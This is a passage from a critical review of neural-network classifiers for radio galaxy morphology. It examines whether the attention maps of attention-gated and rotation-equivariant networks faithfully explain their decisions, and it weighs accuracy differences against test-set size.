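Even the preferred maps match an astronomer's method only loosely. In both main examples, the weights are higher around the galaxy than on it, so the galaxy appears as a dark shape inside a bright area. Features just outside a lobe can depend on the lobe's pixels, so the network could be using the lobes or the outline.

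Bowles and colleagues made more practical use of the maps when they examined eight galaxies that the network misclassified in over 95% of 1,000 randomly transformed copies. For one FRI galaxy, the map was bright over a single lobe in the upper left, and they suggest that the network had misidentified this lobe as a complete FRII galaxy. For the only FRII galaxy among the eight, they suspect that a second object in the lower right caused the error. These hypotheses are useful, but the researchers did not test the second directly by setting that object's pixels to zero and running the network again.

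### Symmetry without attention

Between the two attention studies, Scaife and Porter built the first radio galaxy classifier with rotation and reflection symmetry. It has two convolutional layers and no attention. They trained ordinary and equivariant versions five times each on the confident labels, using random rotations in every run. They then tested them on 104 galaxies at nine angles.

The ordinary network averaged 94.0% accuracy, and the best equivariant one, with $D_{16}$ symmetry, averaged 96.6%. All eight symmetry groups tested did better than no symmetry, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. This consistency is encouraging, but all the networks were tested on the same 104 confidently labelled galaxies, so the advantage could come from the same two or three galaxies each time. Adding the galaxies with uncertain labels to the test set lowered accuracy to 82.6% without symmetry and 85.3% with $D_{16}$.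 The review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) cites the study as evidence that equivariant networks learn from fewer examples and are more reliable.

Scaife and Porter also measured how the network's confidence changed as they rotated the image of a galaxy. They ran each image through the network 50 times while switching off a random half of the units in one layer, which gives a spread of probabilities for each class. They then measured the overlap between the two spreads, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete overlap. For one galaxy, the ordinary network had high confidence in the original orientation but low confidence at several other angles, and the overlap averaged 0.30. The average overlap was below 0.01 for the network with $D_{16}$ symmetry.

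Across the test set, overlap fell noticeably for about 28% of galaxies and rose for about 8%. The test angles were multiples of 20 degrees, while the network's symmetry covers multiples of 22.5 degrees, so some of the benefit extends to angles the symmetry doesn't cover. This is good evidence that built-in symmetry makes the classifier's confidence less dependent on orientation, even after training on rotated images. The evidence is limited to the network's outputs, because the network has no attention map.

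### Adding symmetry to the gates

In their follow-up, Bowles and colleagues combined the two ideas by rebuilding the attention network with symmetry under 4, 8 or 16 rotations, with and without reflections. They also enlarged its filters from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 pixels. They kept the final layers small because a map of the gates' weights cannot represent what large nonlinear layers do afterwards. They trained on 856 images, used 213 to choose when to stop, and tested on 153, including uncertain labels. They trained all the networks with rotated, reflected and slightly rescaled copies of the images.

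| Network | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, no symmetry | 82.9% | 4 hours |
| Attention, no symmetry | 83.8% | 14 hours |
| Attention, $C_4$ | 83.0% | 19 hours |
| Attention, $C_8$ | 82.6% | 20 hours |
| Attention, $C_{16}$ | 82.8% | 33 hours |
| Attention, $D_4$ | 84.1% | 16 hours |
| Attention, $D_8$ | 84.8% | 37 hours |
| Attention, $D_{16}$ | 81.8% | 110 hours |

The best equivariant network was one percentage point more accurate than the attention network without symmetry. With 153 test images, one point is about 1.5 galaxies. If the test galaxies are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is

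$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times0.16}{153}}\approx0.030$$

or 3 points. A different sample of 153 galaxies could easily have moved any of these figures by more than the lead of $D_8$.

Some of this error cancels in a comparison because both networks classified the same galaxies, so the uncertainty depends on how often they disagree. If exactly one of the two is right for 10% of the galaxies, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.10/153}$, or 2.6 points, still well above the observed lead. At that rate of disagreement, a one-point lead would need about 4,000 test galaxies to be twice its standard error. Rotated copies of the same 153 galaxies would not count toward that total. Results also vary between training runs, by about 1.4 points on this test set in Scaife and Porter's study, and the follow-up gives only one result for each network.

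The six equivariant networks have an average accuracy of 83.2%, below the 83.8% of the attention network without built-in symmetry, and only two of the six are more accurate than it. These accuracies don't support Bowles and colleagues' description of the equivariant networks as slightly better overall. Bowles and colleagues do acknowledge that label noise and the size of the test set make it hard to clearly separate the networks' performance.

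The low score for $D_{16}$ may also be due to chance, since the gap between $D_8$ and $D_{16}$ is fewer than five galaxies. The researchers suggest that forcing 16 orientations onto a 5 by 5 filter smoothed away useful detail, but Scaife and Porter used filters of the same size, and $D_{16}$ was their best network. Smoothing might still build up in the attention network because it has more layers.

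Symmetry had a clearer effect on training. The equivariant networks reached a lower error on the training images in fewer passes through them. But each pass took longer, and the full $D_{16}$ run took almost eight times as long as the run without symmetry. These times include training beyond the best point, so stopping early would have shortened every run.

In the example shown, the equivariant maps are also smoother than the ordinary map and show the brightest points of the lobes and jets more clearly. Some of this smoothness probably comes from the steerable filters, which leave out the finest angular detail. The maps also contain the faint residual patterns described earlier. Smoothness doesn't show that a map describes the network's decision better, though an astronomer might prefer the smoother map.

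The study doesn't measure how closely these maps turn with the galaxy. The proof that the gate is equivariant requires every earlier layer to be equivariant too. The grids in the first attention network were 150, 75, 37 and 18 locations wide, and halving a grid of 75 to 37 breaks the symmetry even for quarter turns. If the follow-up kept those sizes, its maps are only approximately equivariant.

### Averages over randomly turned galaxies

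Both attention studies rely heavily on average maps. In the first, Bowles and colleagues made 100 randomly transformed copies of the test set and averaged the maps for each class. The average map had a bright spot in the centre for FRI galaxies and a ring for FRIIs. They conclude that this agrees with how people classify the galaxies, by the bright core of an FRI and the lobes of an FRII.

The images show much the same pattern. Subtracting the average FRII image from the average FRI image shows that FRI galaxies are, on average, brighter at the centre and FRII galaxies are brighter in the first ring around it. A map that only copied each galaxy's brightness would therefore also give a central spot for one class and a ring for the other. So these average maps would be expected from a network that uses the same features as astronomers, but also from a gate that passes whatever is bright.

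Two further results link the maps more closely to the classifier. Before training, the average maps for the two classes were almost the same, and they separated as the network learned, which shows that training shaped the gates. For misclassified galaxies, the average map looked more like that of the predicted class than that of the true class. This second result is less persuasive, because an FRI galaxy classified as FRII probably looks like an FRII, and its brightness pattern would also resemble that of the wrong class.

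Averages can also hide what happens in individual images. The researchers found the average sigmoid maps reassuring because they neatly traced the blank space around the galaxies, but considered the sigmoid maps of single galaxies unhelpful, and a single map is all a user gets when asking about one galaxy.

The follow-up compares average attention maps from networks with and without built-in symmetry, again over randomly transformed copies. For each network, it shows the difference between the FRI and FRII averages. This difference is nearly symmetric for the $D_8$ network and lopsided for the ordinary one. Bowles and colleagues take the lopsidedness as a departure from how an expert would work.

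For the equivariant network, the symmetry follows from the way the average is made. If $A$ is an equivariant map and $G$ is its group, the average over all transformed copies of one galaxy is

$$M=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}A(g\cdot x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g\cdot A(x)$$

Applying any transformation $h$ in the group only reorders the terms, so $h\cdot M=M$. For example, if a galaxy has one bright lobe on its right and the map highlights only that lobe, no single map is symmetric, but the average over all the rotated copies has a spot in every direction. Random rotations by any angle have the same effect, apart from small errors from interpolation and the limited number of copies. Averaging over many galaxies and subtracting one class's map from the other's preserve the symmetry.

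The picture was therefore bound to be nearly symmetric, whatever the network had learned. An equivariant gate with untrained parameters would also produce a nearly symmetric picture, as would the fixed ring from the earlier example. The symmetry is a sign that the software works, but it is not evidence of how the classifier reasons. The distance of the bright areas from the centre is more informative, because symmetry doesn't determine it. A perfectly equivariant network could still produce the ring for FRI galaxies and the central spot for FRII galaxies.

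Randomly rotating the images removes any preferred direction from them, so the lopsidedness of the average map must come from the network, unless it is an accident of the particular copies. Bowles and colleagues call the asymmetry statistically significant but don't describe a test. If they are right, the ordinary network's map does not turn with the galaxy, even though training included rotated and reflected copies. This is direct evidence from attention maps that data augmentation does not always make maps consistent.

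The ordinary network's uneven average map doesn't show that its labels depend on orientation, or that the map is unfaithful. The features at each location could compensate for the uneven weights, as in the earlier example of a map that was always brighter at the top. A symmetric average wouldn't have ruled out errors either, because they would cancel if the map leaned left for half the galaxies and right for the other half. Turning each galaxy, turning its map back and comparing it with the original map would reveal the problem in both cases.

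### The tests that are missing

Neither attention study reports a perturbation test. Their evidence that the maps explain the classifiers' decisions is visual, and Poolpol and colleagues note that earlier research has shown that visual inspection is not enough to establish faithfulness. In the first study, no independent astronomers rated the maps or marked the regions they would use, so the researchers themselves judged whether the maps agreed with experts.

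Radio galaxy images are well suited to tests that set pixels to zero, because most of their pixels are already zero and the change looks less unnatural than a black square on a photograph. The test would need to compare the attention ranking with a random ranking and a ranking by brightness. If removing the pixels with high attention weights changed the label no faster than removing the brightest pixels, the attention map would provide no information beyond the image itself.

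A more specific check of whether a network uses the astronomers' labelling rule would be to draw artificial galaxies with two bright spots and move the spots apart while keeping the total extent fixed. A network that uses the rule should switch from FRI to FRII when $R$ is near 0.5. One that responds mainly to a bright core or to the galaxy's outline would switch at a different value or not at all. This would test the claim about astronomers' reasoning better than any map could, because a map shows where the weights are high but not whether the network compares two distances.

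### Follow-ups to 2026

Later work on radio galaxies has not filled the gap. The review *Advances on the Classification of Radio Image Cubes* (Ndung'u, Grobler and colleagues, 2023) repeats that attention gates make networks easier to interpret and help to trace the causes of errors, but cites no test of the maps. Most newer studies use Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps, even when the studies call them attention maps. For example, *Multi-branch classification of diffuse cluster radio emission* (2026) lays Grad-CAM maps over images of galaxy clusters to show which regions drive the decision.

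Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods*, compared ten saliency methods on MiraBest galaxies. They judged the maps by eye, using three galaxies of each class, and left quantitative measures to future work. They preferred Grad-CAM and two related methods because these highlighted the centres of FRI galaxies and the outer regions of FRII galaxies, a criterion that again favours maps that look right.

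*RGC* (Hossain, Shahal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the Manchester comparison. Its classifier builds on the FRI and FRII classifier in *Morphological Classification of Radio Galaxies using Semi-Supervised Group Equivariant CNNs* (Hossain, Roy and colleagues, 2023). It sorts 2,060 galaxies into four classes, adding two kinds of galaxy with bent jets. It was about as accurate as the best of five ordinary networks, with a class-averaged F1 score of 0.79 against 0.80. Its Grad-CAM maps followed the lobes, jets and bends much more closely than the ordinary networks' maps, which tended to show round blobs or diffuse patches.

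Hossain and colleagues call this greater fidelity, but they measured how well each map matched a mask of the galaxy's bright pixels. A copy of that mask would get a perfect score even though no network produced it. The scores were also a poor guide to accuracy. A vision transformer scored close to the equivariant network on this measure but was the least accurate of the six models, with an F1 score below 0.7.

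The comparison can't isolate the effect of symmetry either, because the networks differed in other ways. The equivariant network was pretrained on 20,000 unlabelled radio images, and the others on ImageNet photographs. Its map also came from the second layer of a shallow network, where features still follow the image closely, while the other maps came from different layers of much deeper networks. The equivariant network's map hardly changed as the network learned to tell the four classes apart. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that the map depends little on what the classifier learned. Replacing the trained parameters with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

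Another approach is to give the classifier measurements that don't depend on orientation. Lines and colleagues took the parts of a galaxy above several brightness thresholds and calculated their area, their perimeter and the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. They also measured texture and outline. In their example, a high threshold leaves one bright piece of the FRI galaxy and two of the FRII galaxy. Classifiers using these measurements were less accurate than convolutional networks but needed about 50 times less computing time. An astronomer can check a count of bright pieces against the image without an attention map, but how the classifier uses that count would still need testing.
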